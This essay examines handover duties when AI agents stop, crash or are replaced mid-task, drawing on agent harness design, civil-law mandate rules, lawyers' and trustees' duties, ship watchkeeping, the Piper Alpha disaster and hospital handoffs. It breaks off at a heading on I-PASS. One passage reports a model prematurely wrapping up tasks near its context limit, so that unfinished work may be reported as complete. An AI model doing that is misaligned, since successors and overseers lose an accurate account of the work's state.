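# Handover duties when an AI agent stops, fails or is replaced mid-task

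## What a handover is and when an AI agent needs one

A handover is the transfer of an unfinished task, with its information and responsibility, from one worker to another. People in medicine and software often call this a "handoff". The worker who leaves is the predecessor, and the worker who carries on is the successor. The takeover is the successor's part, from first reading the state of the work to finishing it. Hospitals and ships have depended on handovers for as long as people there have worked in shifts. AI agents began to need them when companies started giving agents tasks that last for hours or days. An agent that stops partway through such a task may leave edited files and incomplete payments that another agent or a person then has to make sense of.

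### Agents, harnesses and context windows

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a program or editing a file, as well as by answering in text. The model itself only produces text, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads the request, runs the command and passes the result back to the model. It also stores the agent's files and can stop the agent. According to *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool.

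*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new query carries the history of the earlier ones, so the prompt grows with every step.

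Every model's context window limits this growth. The window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account in one query, including its own reply, and is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the whole window. The model has no other memory of the task, so anything that drops out of the window is lost unless the agent or the harness has saved it elsewhere.

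### Why long tasks outlast a single run

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

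METR warns against reading a 16-hour horizon as the time an agent runs, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 16-hour task may therefore take an agent only a few hours. The horizon also implies that about half of the attempts at tasks of this length fail, and a failed attempt leaves something behind for whoever tries next.

For handovers, METR's account of what makes a task long is more useful than the number of hours. METR does not count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could split the problems. Its typical long task is repairing a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that "only make sense if you know what you already tried". Such work is the hardest to hand over because so much of what the successor needs to know is which attempts failed.

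Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reports that developers are asking agents to do work that spans hours or even days. That work doesn't fit in a single context window. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani observes that even a million-token window fills up, and that no window now planned will hold a 24-hour run. He adds that models perform worse well before they reach the limit. The work then has to continue in a new session, which starts blank. Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

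### How an agent leaves a task

An agent that is ordered to stop can still write a handover note if the harness delivers the order as a message in the conversation, because the agent then gets at least one more turn. It gets no further turn if the harness ends the process instead. A controlled stop needs more time than an uncontrolled one because it first brings the system into a state where it can be left alone.

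An agent that crashes has no time to write a handover, so everything its successor will need must already be stored outside the part that failed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company learned this from a service that runs agents for its customers. At first, the harness, the working files and the session record sat in one container, an isolated environment on a server, and when the container failed, the session was lost. Unresponsive sessions were also hard to diagnose, because a bug in the harness looked the same from outside as a dropped network packet or a dead container. To find out more, engineers had to go into the container, which often held users' data.

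Anthropic then moved the session record out of the harness and into a log. The harness adds each event to the log as it happens, and after a crash a new harness fetches the log and resumes from the last event. In any such scheme, if the crash comes after an action but before the harness logs it, the successor cannot tell from the log whether the action took place. Breakdowns are common enough for this to matter. A full evaluation at METR involves about 1,000 agent runs and should in theory take about a day, but it often needs restarts because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing.

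Replacement by another model or by a person is usually planned, which leaves time for a proper briefing. The exception is when a person takes over because something is going wrong at that moment. Models and people also need different briefings, because a new model can take in a long history of tool calls in one query if it fits in the context window, while a person would need hours to read it.

Finally, an agent may continue from a summary of its own history. In this process, called compaction, the harness replaces the full history with a short summary as the context window fills, which loses some detail. There is time to write the summary because a harness such as Codex starts compaction at a set threshold, before the window is full. Users may notice no change, since the same model carries on under the same name. This is still a handover, because the model that continues has only the summary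 to work from. As *Coding agent fundamentals* puts it, "no identity crosses sessions", and an agent cannot recognise its own earlier work.

Advance notice of a stop can itself cause problems. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit. Engineers added resets to the harness to prevent this, but the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't have the problem, so the resets were no longer useful. The episode still shows one way a predecessor may report unfinished work as complete.

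### Four duties towards the successor

The predecessor's first duty is to keep the work recoverable, so that someone else can resume from a saved state (a checkpoint) without the predecessor's help. This duty applies throughout the task, because an agent that plans to save everything at the end leaves nothing to resume from if it crashes midway.

The agent must also record the state of the work truthfully: what it has finished, what it has not, and where it is unsure. An agent can write a false record without intending to deceive. *Coding agent fundamentals* recounts an experiment in which the software company LangChain raised an agent's score on a test of 89 computer tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness, not the model. The original agent wrote a solution, reread its code, judged it correct and stopped. Requiring the agent to run a check contributed more to the gain than any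 other change. A record that marks a step as done is therefore much more useful if it also names the check that confirmed it.

The third duty is to leave no irreversible step half done. An irreversible step is an action that nobody can undo, or that can be undone only with great difficulty, such as sending an email or deleting data without a backup. The agent should begin such a step only if it has reason to expect that it can finish. No agent can rule out a crash, but it can write down what it is about to do before doing it, so that its successor at least knows where to look.

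Last, the predecessor must brief the successor, because a complete and truthful log may still be a poor briefing. The log in Anthropic's service lets a new agent fetch chosen stretches of the history, such as the events just before a certain moment, but the agent has to know which moment matters. A briefing picks out the goal, the limits the user set, the attempts that failed and the next step. METR designs its test tasks to be self-contained, so that they are fair to both agents and people, and compares them to work for a new hire or freelance contractor with little prior context. A successor without a briefing has as little context as the new hire, but its job may depend on hours of earlier decisions.

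All four are forward-looking duties of a role, meaning that they state what anyone in that position must do. A lifeguard, for example, must watch the water until the relief arrives, and we can say so before any accident and without knowing who will be on duty. Blame is assigned after a harm, by asking whether a particular person knew of the danger, could have acted differently and deserves reproach. Those questions are awkward to ask about software, and whether something that nobody can blame can hold a duty in the full sense is a separate problem. We can set out the requirements of the role without solving it. *Coding agent fundamentals* lists them in advance, in two columns. The agent must report results and remaining uncertainty, while the user must choose permissions and accept or reject the outcome.

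The agent doesn't have to carry out every duty itself. In Anthropic's service the harness writes the log, so the work stays recoverable even if the model never writes a note. But the reasons for abandoning an approach may be available only to the model. Before the harness or the model starts, the company that runs the agent decides where the log is kept, how many seconds pass between an order to stop and the end of the process, and whether a successor may open the files. After a crash the agent can do nothing, so the handover depends entirely on these earlier arrangements.

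### An example: 1,000 customer records

Suppose that a company asks an agent to copy 1,000 customer records, numbered 1 to 1,000, from an old system into a new one. When all the records are across, the company will delete the old system. The operator stops the agent after 600 records. By METR's standard this is a short job done many times over, the kind that is easiest to pass on. Even so, the successor must know a good deal:

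- which 600 records the agent copied, by number, since the total does not identify them;
- whether it was in the middle of another record when it stopped;
- what it changed or left out on the way, for instance records without an email address;
- what the new system does with a record that arrives twice: refuse it, overwrite the first copy or create a second entry;
- why the operator stopped the work, and whether anyone has approved its continuation.

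The last point is easy to forget. If the operator stepped in because the agent was garbling telephone numbers, a successor that continues in exactly the same way will garble another 400.

Now let the new system create a fresh entry for every record that arrives, and let the successor guess.

| What the agent did | What the successor assumes | What the successor copies | Result in the new system |
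|---|---|---|---|
| Copied 1 to 600 | Nothing is done | 1 to 1,000 | 1,600 entries, 600 customers twice |
| Copied 1 to 600 | The first 650 are done | 651 to 1,000 | 950 entries, 50 customers missing |
| Copied 1,000 down to 401 | The first 600 are done | 601 to 1,000 | 1,000 entries, 400 customers twice and 400 missing |

The third mistake is the worst because the total is correct. Someone who only counts the entries will find the expected 1,000 and approve the deletion of the old system, which will permanently erase records 1 to 400. The company can repair all three mistakes until it deletes the old system. If the new system overwrote existing records, it would avoid the duplicates, but if a customer had corrected an address there since the first copy, the second copy would restore the old address.

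The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the agent deletes each old record as it copies records to a new system. If it copies a record first and stops before deleting the original, the record is in both systems and the successor can find it. If it deletes the original first and stops before writing the copy, the record is in neither system, and the only copy may be in the context window of an agent that is no longer running.

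Most of this is easy to prevent. The agent or its harness notes each record's number as soon as the new system confirms that the record has arrived. The successor subtracts that list from the full 1,000, copies the remaining 400 records, and individually checks the one that may have been under way at the stop. Less frequent notes leave more records in doubt. If the agent notes its progress only after every 250 records, the last note before the stop is at 500, and a successor that relies on it will copy 100 records a second time.

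## What the law asks of human agents who leave before the work is done

People who act for others sometimes die, resign or lose their client's trust before the work is done. Some of the oldest rules for these situations belong to the contract of mandate, which continental European legal systems took from Roman law. In a mandate, one person, the principal, authorises another, the mandatary, to handle a matter on the principal's behalf. English-speaking lawyers call the mandatary an agent, and used the word this way long before anyone applied it to a program.

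### Death and resignation under a mandate

Under French law, an agent's mandate ends when the principal dies, but Article 1991 of the Civil Code still requires the agent to finish what he had already begun if delay would be dangerous. The rule dates from the first edition of the Code in 1804, which Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces. The French wording for this danger is "péril en la demeure", where *demeure* is an old legal word for delay. A modern translation, *Article 1991 of the French Civil Code*, translates the phrase as "peril in the house", which would limit the duty to dangers such as a house fire.

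Suppose a merchant asks a friend to sell a shipload of oranges, and dies when the friend has sold half of them. The friend must sell the rest, because the oranges would otherwise rot. If the cargo were timber, he could stop and wait for the heirs' instructions. Louisiana, whose private law has French roots, has the same rule. Under the text in PocketLaw's *Acts of the mandatary after principal's death*, the mandatary (the agent) must complete the undertaking if delay would cause injury.

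The German Civil Code, in the translation available from the Federal Ministry of Justice, requires less. A mandate usually survives the principal's death. If it ends, section 672 obliges the mandatary to continue only while delay would be dangerous, and only until the heir or legal representative can make other arrangements. The law treats the mandate as still in force for that period, so the mandatary keeps the authority as well as the duty to act. The friend could stop selling oranges once the heirs had had time to find another dealer. The Swiss statute, *The Code of Obligations* (1911), has a similar rule, which also applies when the principal goes bankrupt or loses legal capacity.

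The French rule suits tasks that nobody else could take over in time. An AI agent can often be replaced within minutes, so the German rule, which suits tasks a replacement can pick up, is the better model for most of its work.

A mandatary may also resign. Under article 2007 of the French Code, he must then compensate the principal for any harm the resignation causes, unless he could not continue without considerable loss to himself. Section 671(2) of the German Code requires him to give notice in time for the principal to arrange for someone else to do the work. If he leaves sooner without a compelling reason, he owes damages. Neither code forces him to keep working. Under article 404 of the Swiss *Code of Obligations*, either the mandatary or the principal owes damages for ending the mandate at a bad time.

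If the mandatary dies, the duty falls on the heirs. Article 2010 of the French Code requires them to notify the principal and meanwhile to do what the circumstances demand in the principal's interest. Section 673 of the German Code is similar, but the heirs have to continue the work only if postponement is dangerous. These demands are modest because the heirs never agreed to do the work and may know nothing about it. A broker's widow who finds a client's unsigned contracts on his desk has to write to the client, and if an option to buy expires the next day, she may have to act on it herself, but she doesn't have to take over as broker.

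Both codes also require the mandatary to account for the work and to hand over what he received while doing it. Section 666 of the German Code adds a duty to report on the state of the work whenever the principal asks. A principal who has asked regularly will have a fairly recent report if the mandatary suddenly dies.

### Lawyers who withdraw and trustees who step down

The American Bar Association (ABA) drafts model rules of conduct for lawyers, which states adopt with their own changes. Rule 1.16(d) covers lawyers whose work for a client ends, whether they withdrew or the client dismissed them. The version that the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes requires the lawyer to take reasonably practicable steps to protect the client's interests, such as giving notice, allowing time to hire another lawyer, handing over papers and refunding fees not yet earned. The lawyer must stay on if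 a court orders it, even with a good reason to leave.

According to the commentary in Maine's version of the rule, *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.16*, even a lawyer whom the client has discharged unfairly must take all reasonable steps to limit the consequences for the client. An AI agent whose operator stops it by mistake should likewise take such steps, including leaving the files in order, though the mistake may be a reason to restart the task later.

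It is less clear what the papers include. ABA Journal's *Which papers do lawyers have to return to former clients* describes an ethics opinion about a municipality that asked its lawyer of ten years to give its new counsel every file, open and closed. The Model Rules entitle a client to "papers and property" without defining them, though Minnesota has added its own list. The definition matters because a lawyer's file may contain notes on arguments the lawyer considered and dropped. Without those notes, a successor may take weeks to rediscover why an argument fails, and an agent that inherits a half-repaired program may likewise have to rediscover why a fix fails.

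Trustees, who manage property for the benefit of other people, face a stricter rule under section 707 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have enacted. In the Illinois version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Delivery of property by former trustee*, a trustee who resigns or is removed by a court keeps the duties of a trustee until the successor has the property. The former trustee must also deliver it without delay. The rule does not apply if a co-trustee remains in office or a court orders otherwise. The Maine Legislature's *Delivery of property by former trustee* also covers trustees who have become disqualified.

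A former trustee's duties continue in full, but their powers shrink to those needed to protect the property. They may renew the insurance on a house, for example, but may not sell it to buy shares. Similarly, when an AI agent leaves a task, its operator could reduce its permissions instead of cutting off all access, so that it can still close a file or cancel a pending transfer but cannot begin anything new.

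### Help that stops halfway

Mandataries, lawyers and trustees all agreed to take on their work. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, also imposes duties on people who help without being obliged to. The rule is usually stated as it appears in section 324 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that courts often follow. The Pennsylvania decision *Filter v. McCabe* (1998) quotes the section in full. It applies to anyone who takes charge of a helpless person without a duty to do so. Under part (b), a helper who stops and leaves the person worse off than when the helper took charge is liable for the resulting bodily harm.

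LawShelf's *Aid In Emergency*, a guide for students, gives the example of a man who breaks both legs on a busy sidewalk. If a rescuer drags him into an empty building, then loses interest and leaves, the man's legs are no worse, but passersby can no longer see him. According to LawShelf, some states require a rescuer to finish the rescue, while others let the rescuer stop at any time, provided the victim is no worse off than if the rescuer had never helped.

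The Restatement compares the victim's position at the end with the position at the start, while LawShelf's slightly different test compares it with what would have happened without the rescuer. The difference is important when work has a deadline. An accountant might take on a tax return, do nothing for ten days and give up the day before it is due. The return is in the same state as before, but the client is worse off by LawShelf's test, because another accountant could have completed it in those ten days. The Restatement's test can reach the same result only if we count the lost time as part of the client's position. Section 324 would not cover the accountant, since it concerns bodily harm to helpless people, but the comparison is useful well beyond rescues.

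*Farwell v. Keaton*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1976, shows how such a loss can be fatal. A young man drove his badly beaten friend around for about two hours, then left him unresponsive in a car in the driveway of the friend's grandparents. He didn't tell the grandparents, who would certainly have taken over. They found their grandson the next morning, and he died three days later. The court held that someone who takes charge of a situation enters into a relation that carries responsibility, and it upheld the jury's verdict against the young man.

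### Changing the watch at sea

Ships change officers several times a day, so their rules are more practical than those of the civil codes. Chapter VIII of the STCW Code, the international code on the training and watchkeeping of seafarers, is titled *Standards regarding watchkeeping*. It says the officer in charge of navigation may never leave the bridge "until properly relieved". If the watch is due to change during a manoeuvre to avoid a hazard, the change must wait until the manoeuvre is complete. If the hazard is another ship, the outgoing officer already knows what that ship has been doing and how much of the turn remains, while a replacement would have to learn this as the ships drew closer.

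An outgoing officer with reason to believe that the successor cannot carry out the duties effectively must not hand over the watch and must notify the master. In the engine room, this duty applies only if the successor is "obviously" incapable, and the officer notifies the chief engineer instead. In either case, the officer postpones the handover and involves a superior, who can find someone else, but the officer is not entitled to keep the post indefinitely.

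Relieving officers must personally check the ship's position, course and speed, the master's standing orders, compass errors, the condition of the equipment and the movements of nearby ships. At night they may not take over until their eyes have adjusted to the dark, so the two officers share the bridge for a while, with the first still in charge. A new AI agent also needs time to read the files before it can act safely. An operator who has the choice should therefore keep the old agent running until the new one has read them.

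Much of the information is handed over in written records. Before going off duty, the engineer in charge must make sure the log covers everything that happened to the machinery during the watch. When maintenance is under way, the log must also show which equipment the crew worked on, who was involved and which safety steps they took, partly "for the benefit of relieving officers".

The Code also specifies when responsibility passes. If the master comes onto the bridge, the officer of the watch remains responsible until the master specifically announces that he or she is taking over and both understand this. Similarly, under article 2006 of French law, appointing a new mandatary for the same business dismisses the old one from the day the old one receives notice. Without a defined moment of transfer, two people may both act, or each may assume that the other is acting. The same problem arises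 in software. If a harness starts a replacement because the first agent has stopped responding, but that agent was only slow, both may send the same invoices.

### Why leaving carries duties

Reliance explains much of these rules. A principal who has hired someone stops looking for anyone else, and a client with a lawyer doesn't prepare the case alone. For this reason, the German mandatary's duties last until the principal can make other arrangements, and the ABA rule allows time to hire new counsel. Once the principal has had a fair chance to find a replacement, reliance no longer justifies keeping the agent from leaving.

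However, reliance does not explain every case. A rescuer may not abandon an unconscious man worse off, even though the man relies on nobody. The reason is that an interrupted act can do more harm than no act at all. A surgeon who has opened a patient and an officer halfway through a turn have both created a danger that only further work will remove. An AI agent that deletes a customer record before copying it creates the same kind of danger.

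The duties concerning records and reports have another basis, which is that the person leaving often knows things about the work that nobody else does. They still know those things after their authority ends, so it is reasonable for the duty to account to outlast the mandate. A dead mandatary's heirs know almost nothing about the work, but they know that the mandatary is dead and they have the papers. Their legal duties are based on those two facts and go little further.

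### Who can claim the duty

A predecessor may owe a careful handover to several people, and they need not want the same thing.

| Who leaves | Who takes over | Whom the duty mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatary | The principal, the heirs or a new mandatary | The principal or the heirs |
| Lawyer | New counsel | The client |
| Trustee | Successor trustee | The beneficiaries |
| Rescuer | Anyone else who can help | The injured person |
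| Watch officer | Relieving officer | Those on board, other ships and the sea |
| Farm tenant in France | Incoming tenant | The incoming tenant |

Most rows leave the successor out of the last column, which supports the objection that a duty to a successor is perhaps only a duty to the principal in another form. A lawyer sends files to new counsel because the client is entitled to them. Guidance from the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation* extends the withdrawing lawyer's duties to cases where the new lawyer asks for input directly, but the purpose is still to protect the client. Likewise, a successor trustee receives the house only to look after it for the beneficiaries.

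The French farm tenant is harder to explain in this way. Under article 1777 of the Civil Code, in the 1804 text that Criminocorpus reproduces, the outgoing farmer must leave the incoming one suitable lodging and other facilities for the next year's work. The incoming farmer must provide lodging and facilities for using up the fodder and bringing in the remaining harvests. The two farmers owe each other these duties even though they have no contract with each other. A comparable German rule, section 596b, fits the objection better. The departing tenant must leave enough produce to keep the farm going until the next harvest, but if this is more than the tenant received at the start, the landowner pays for the difference.

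The objection is right about most of what a successor needs, because the principal can waive the duty to pass it on. A client may tell a former lawyer not to discuss the case with the new one, and the lawyer should then keep quiet. But the objection is wrong about information that protects the successor from harm. Suppose a shipowner asks an engineer not to log a faulty valve, because a repair would delay the ship. The next engineer may open that valve and be burned. The owner cannot release the first engineer from the duty to warn, because the danger is to someone else.

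Under article 2005, a principal who ends the mandate but tells only the mandatary remains bound to third parties who deal with the mandatary without knowing it has ended. The principal can recover from the mandatary, but the third parties' deals stand. A company that replaces an AI purchasing agent would be wise to tell its suppliers and cancel the old agent's credentials at the same time.

For AI agents, the objection is stronger when the successor is another program. If a poor handover note makes the second agent waste three hours, whoever pays for those hours bears the loss. The objection is weaker when the successor is a person, who can get hurt or be blamed for the first agent's mistakes. Even where only the principal can claim the duty, what the departing agent must hand over depends on what the successor needs. For example, a departing lawyer fails the client by leaving a briefing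 that confuses the new lawyer, even if the client is satisfied with it.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

An AI agent has no heirs, but when it stops, its operator can do what articles 2010 and 673 require of a dead mandatary's heirs. The operator can notice that the agent has crashed, inform the user and keep the files safe until someone takes over. It should be excused less readily than heirs, who did not decide how the mandatary kept his papers, because it chose the logging system and knew that agents crash.

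The civil codes also rely on damages, which do not work on an AI agent because it has no money to lose and seldom decides to leave. The financial pressure has to fall on the operator instead. The Swiss rule is a useful precedent because it makes even a principal pay for ending the work at a bad moment.

The duty to judge a successor's fitness also transfers poorly, because an AI agent often doesn't know which model or person will continue its work. If it does know and has doubts, the ship's rule suggests that it should report them to a person and accept that person's decision. Watch officers have no power to use such doubts to avoid being replaced, so an agent that did this would be claiming more power than they have.

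The rules on a principal's death do not permit an AI agent to continue after an order to stop. The friend with the oranges must carry on because the merchant can no longer decide, whereas an operator who orders a stop has decided. Article 2004 of the French Code lets a principal revoke a mandate at any time. German law makes the same distinction in section 674, which treats a mandate as continuing for a mandatary who has not yet heard of its end, unless the principal revoked it. Whether a dangerous step already under way justifies an exception is a separate question, which the robotaxi company Cruise faced in 2023.

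Unlike a dead mandatary, an AI agent can sometimes answer questions after it has stopped. If the operator has saved the agent's full history and still has access to the model, the operator can load that history and ask why the agent abandoned an approach. The answer may be unreliable, because the model will be reconstructing its reasons from the record, so a successor should check the answer against the files.

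## Piper Alpha, 1988: a repair left half finished between shifts

On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha took a safety valve off a pump. Nobody logged the job for the next shift, as a ship's engineer would have had to do. The night shift, unaware that the valve was missing, began restarting the pump. The explosion and fires that followed killed 167 people, more than any other offshore oil and gas accident. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which sat for 180 days and reported in November 1990.

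### Two pumps and a missing valve

The oil company Occidental operated Piper Alpha, a platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Compressing and cooling the gas from the field turned part of it into condensate, a flammable liquid that is mostly propane. The platform had two pumps, A and B, for injecting this liquid into the oil pipeline to shore, and normally one ran while the other stood by. According to SPE's *Process Safety*, each pump had a pressure safety valve, which released liquid if the pressure rose too high. Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, explain that the released liquid had to drain into a vessel, so the designers put pump A's valve on the floor above, about 8 metres up and 15 metres away.

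*Background* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) summarises what witnesses told the inquiry about the day. In the morning a crew took out a permit for maintenance on pump A, which had a vibrating coupling and was also due for its two-yearly service. Its safety valve was the last on the platform still waiting for recertification, so the crew used the shutdown to remove it in the early afternoon. They almost certainly closed the open pipework with blind flanges, which are solid plates bolted over the end of a pipe.

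The valve passed its test, but the crew did not refit it that evening because, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), no lifting equipment was available to hoist it into place. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American engineering institute's summary of the Cullen report, records that the crew could have worked overtime but decided to finish the next day. A supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job.

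About three and a half hours later, at 21:45, pump B stopped and would not restart. Condensate kept collecting in the vessel that fed the pumps, and the platform could not keep producing for long without a working pump. The operators knew that pump A was out of service for maintenance that had not yet begun. Macleod and Richardson think it was not unreasonable, on that information, to consider starting it. A production supervisor collected pump A's permit in the control room and signed it off, and the maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. At about 22:00 there was an explosion in Module C, the gas compression area, where the valve had been.

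The inquiry thought that a leak of as little as 30 kilograms of condensate could have caused the explosion. The blast broke an oil line, and over the next 80 minutes the fire burst three gas pipelines that linked Piper Alpha to other platforms. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Two members of a rescue boat's crew also died.

Other failures besides the missing valve contributed to these deaths. The fire pumps were on manual start so that divers would not be sucked in, and nobody could get through the smoke to start them. Many men waited in the accommodation block for instructions that never came. Cullen believed that an order to escape by any means might have saved a significant number of them, according to the energy secretary's statement in Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates.

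### How certain the cause is

The inquiry concluded that a leak from the blind flange most likely caused the first explosion. It could not be more certain because most of the platform lay on the sea bed and no senior member of its management team had survived, nor had anyone who saw the gas cloud in Module C. Investigators judged it impractical to raise the equipment for examination.

Several other explanations were possible. Liquid might have entered a compressor and wrecked it. Or hydrates, ice-like solids, might have stopped pump B and then blocked the pipe behind its own safety valve, so that the valve failed when the operators tried to restart the pump. Sylvester-Evans, whose firm investigated the causes for the Crown, reports that the Crown considered the hydrate theory technically feasible. But it needed a complicated chain of events, and the survivors' evidence pointed against it.

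Later accounts often leave out this doubt. Loss Prevention Bulletin, for instance, states as fact that the operators restarted pump A and that the flanges then leaked. The evidence about the paperwork is stronger than the evidence about the leak. Searchers found a copy of the valve's permit in the accommodation module, and both supervisors are known to have signed off the permit for the pump. So even if something else caused the explosion, the night shift was preparing to run a pump that had no safety valve.

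### What the permits were for

A permit to work is a form that controls a job too risky for ordinary instructions. In HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes permits as a means of communication between the people who run a plant and the people who repair it. A job under a permit goes roughly as follows:

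1. A responsible person assesses the job and records what work the crew will do, when, and which parts of the plant are safe.
2. The workers sign the permit to show that they understand the risks and precautions.
3. Someone isolates the equipment, for example by cutting its power and closing its valves.
4. If the crew cannot finish in time, a supervisor suspends the permit. Under the definition of the IChemE Safety Centre, nobody may then continue the work until someone reissues it.
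5. When the work is complete, the crew hands the equipment back and the operators can use it again.

Suspending a permit stops work on the job, but the equipment stays out of use only if it is isolated and people know about the isolation. Occidental's procedure therefore required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the site and sign off the permit together. However, maintenance staff returned permits just as the shifts were changing, when the operators were busy with their own handovers, and got used to signing them alone and leaving them in the control room or the safety office.

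Pump A and its valve had separate permits, and neither referred to the other. Active permits sat in control-room pigeonholes arranged by location. By Sylvester-Evans's account, the pump's permit belonged in the slot for the lower deck and the valve's in the one for Module C. Suspended permits went to the safety office, where staff filed them by trade. CCPS thinks one of the two permits was probably in each room that night, while Macleod and Richardson describe the pump's permit as suspended too. On either account, an operator looking up pump A would not have come across the valve's permit. To find it, he would have had to suspect that it existed and know which trade had done the work.

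Occidental had been warned before the disaster. A rigger died on the platform in September 1987, in an accident that exposed faults in the permits and the shift handovers, and the company pleaded guilty in the case that followed. Early the next year a senior maintenance technician raised concerns about the permits at corporate headquarters. CCPS reports that management heard of no problems from the person who monitored the system and assumed all was well. Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people didn't follow it, that they had too little training and that nobody monitored it properly.

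### Three separate failures

The crew left pump A looking usable. The flange was hard to see from beside the pump, and nobody had tested it for leaks. To start the pump, the operators only needed to restore the electricity, reconnect the air supply to its valves and open them from a nearby panel. Nobody had locked those valves or put solid plates in the pipes to keep liquid out. A tight flange might have held, but the pump would still have run without protection against excess pressure. The arrangement was safe only while pump A stayed off, so everyone had to know not to start it.

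The record was also not tied to the equipment. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) concludes that the operators could not have known about the valve "without actual field verification". But checking the pump itself would not have been enough, because the valve's position was on a different floor.

The spoken handover then omitted the valve. The outgoing shift did discuss the work on pump A, which may have made matters worse. An operator who finds a pump switched off for no known reason is likely to ask why, but the night shift had a true though incomplete explanation, that the pump was waiting for maintenance that had not started. According to Human Factors 101, a website on human error in industry, Cullen found no written procedure for shift handover. The lead production operator decided for himself what to put on his notepad and pass on.

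Fixing any one of these failures might have prevented the restart, but a lock on the pump would have been the most dependable fix, because it would have worked even if the day shift forgot to mention the valve and the night shift read nothing. A better conversation between shifts would have helped only if the outgoing operators knew about the valve, and the supervisor who suspended its permit had not told them how the job stood. Better filing would still have required someone on the night shift to check the files.

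### What the inquiry changed

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that each operator should prepare a "safety case", a formal demonstration that it has its major hazards under control, and that a new installation should not start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Companies would also have to audit what their staff actually did. The government accepted his conclusions and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. According to Hansard's *Offshore installations*, recommendation 34 asked companies to make their permit systems more alike, but Cullen thought a single standard system neither necessary nor practicable.

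HSE's current advice addresses much of what went wrong on Piper Alpha. HSE's *Shift handover* describes three parts: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange information, and the incoming staff cross-check it as they take over. Both sides should meet face to face, communicate in speech and writing, and share responsibility for the result. The content should depend on what the incoming staff need to know, and hospitals have since built this principle into structured spoken handoffs. HSE also recommends planning maintenance to fit within one shift where possible, so that no handover is needed.

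If a job runs past the end of a shift, HSE's permit guidance calls for leaving it in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next shift. It recommends linking related permits and displaying them so that staff can check which equipment is isolated or under repair. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems*, written for inspectors, lists failure to hand over plant in a safe condition as a possible cause of major accidents.

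The problem has persisted despite good advice. In *Shift Handover After Buncefield*, Wilkinson and Lardner (2013) found that failures in shift communication still contributed significantly to major industrial accidents, and that little new research had been done on handover. According to a 2018 report in *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, crews still occasionally removed pumps without closing off the pipes, and companies did not always require locks on isolated valves.

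### Mark the unfinished object itself

Pump B failed only about 15 minutes before the explosion. A successor under that kind of pressure may act before reading any notes, so a worker who leaves a task should put the warning on the unfinished object itself. A safety newsletter from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) similarly advises crews who remove a relief valve to put a numbered tag on the valve and a matching tag on the flange, so that they don't refit the wrong valve.

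On Piper Alpha, a tag on the flange would have hung one floor above the men trying to start the pump. The warning has to be where the successor will act, in this case at the pump's controls. A lock is better than a tag, because a tag works only if someone reads it.

A lock can do harm if it stays in place after the reason for it has passed. On Piper Alpha, staff were supposed to switch the fire pumps to manual when divers were in the water, but diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time, including the night of the fire. A lock should therefore show who set it, why, and when someone may remove it.

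The same applies to the AI agent that stopped after copying 600 of 1,000 customer records. It may leave a good note in its working folder, but the employee who deletes the old system may have no reason to look there. If the agent has permission, it should block deletion in the old system itself and explain there that 400 records exist nowhere else.

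## Hospital shift handoffs and the I-PASS studies

A patient's condition can change overnight, and someone has to decide how to respond, so doctors have few safeguards like the lock missing from Piper Alpha's pump. Hospitals therefore rely heavily on what the day doctor tells the night doctor at the handoff.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a 2025 review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses a definition of a handoff that includes authority as well as information and responsibility. When a day doctor hands a patient to a night doctor, the night doctor gains the authority to change the treatment and becomes the person who must come if the patient gets worse. The handoff has failed if the nurses don't know whom to call, even if the day doctor explained the case perfectly. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*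 (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) examined 74 safety reports from orthopaedic surgery at two American trauma centres. Confusion about who was responsible for the patient (22%) was more common than inadequate information (17%).

According to figures AHRQ cites from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, communication failures contributed to 30% of malpractice claims and more than 1,700 deaths over five years. These figures cover all communication failures, not just those in handoffs. A bad handoff is also usually one failure among several, so the harm it does by itself is hard to estimate.

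### The five elements of I-PASS

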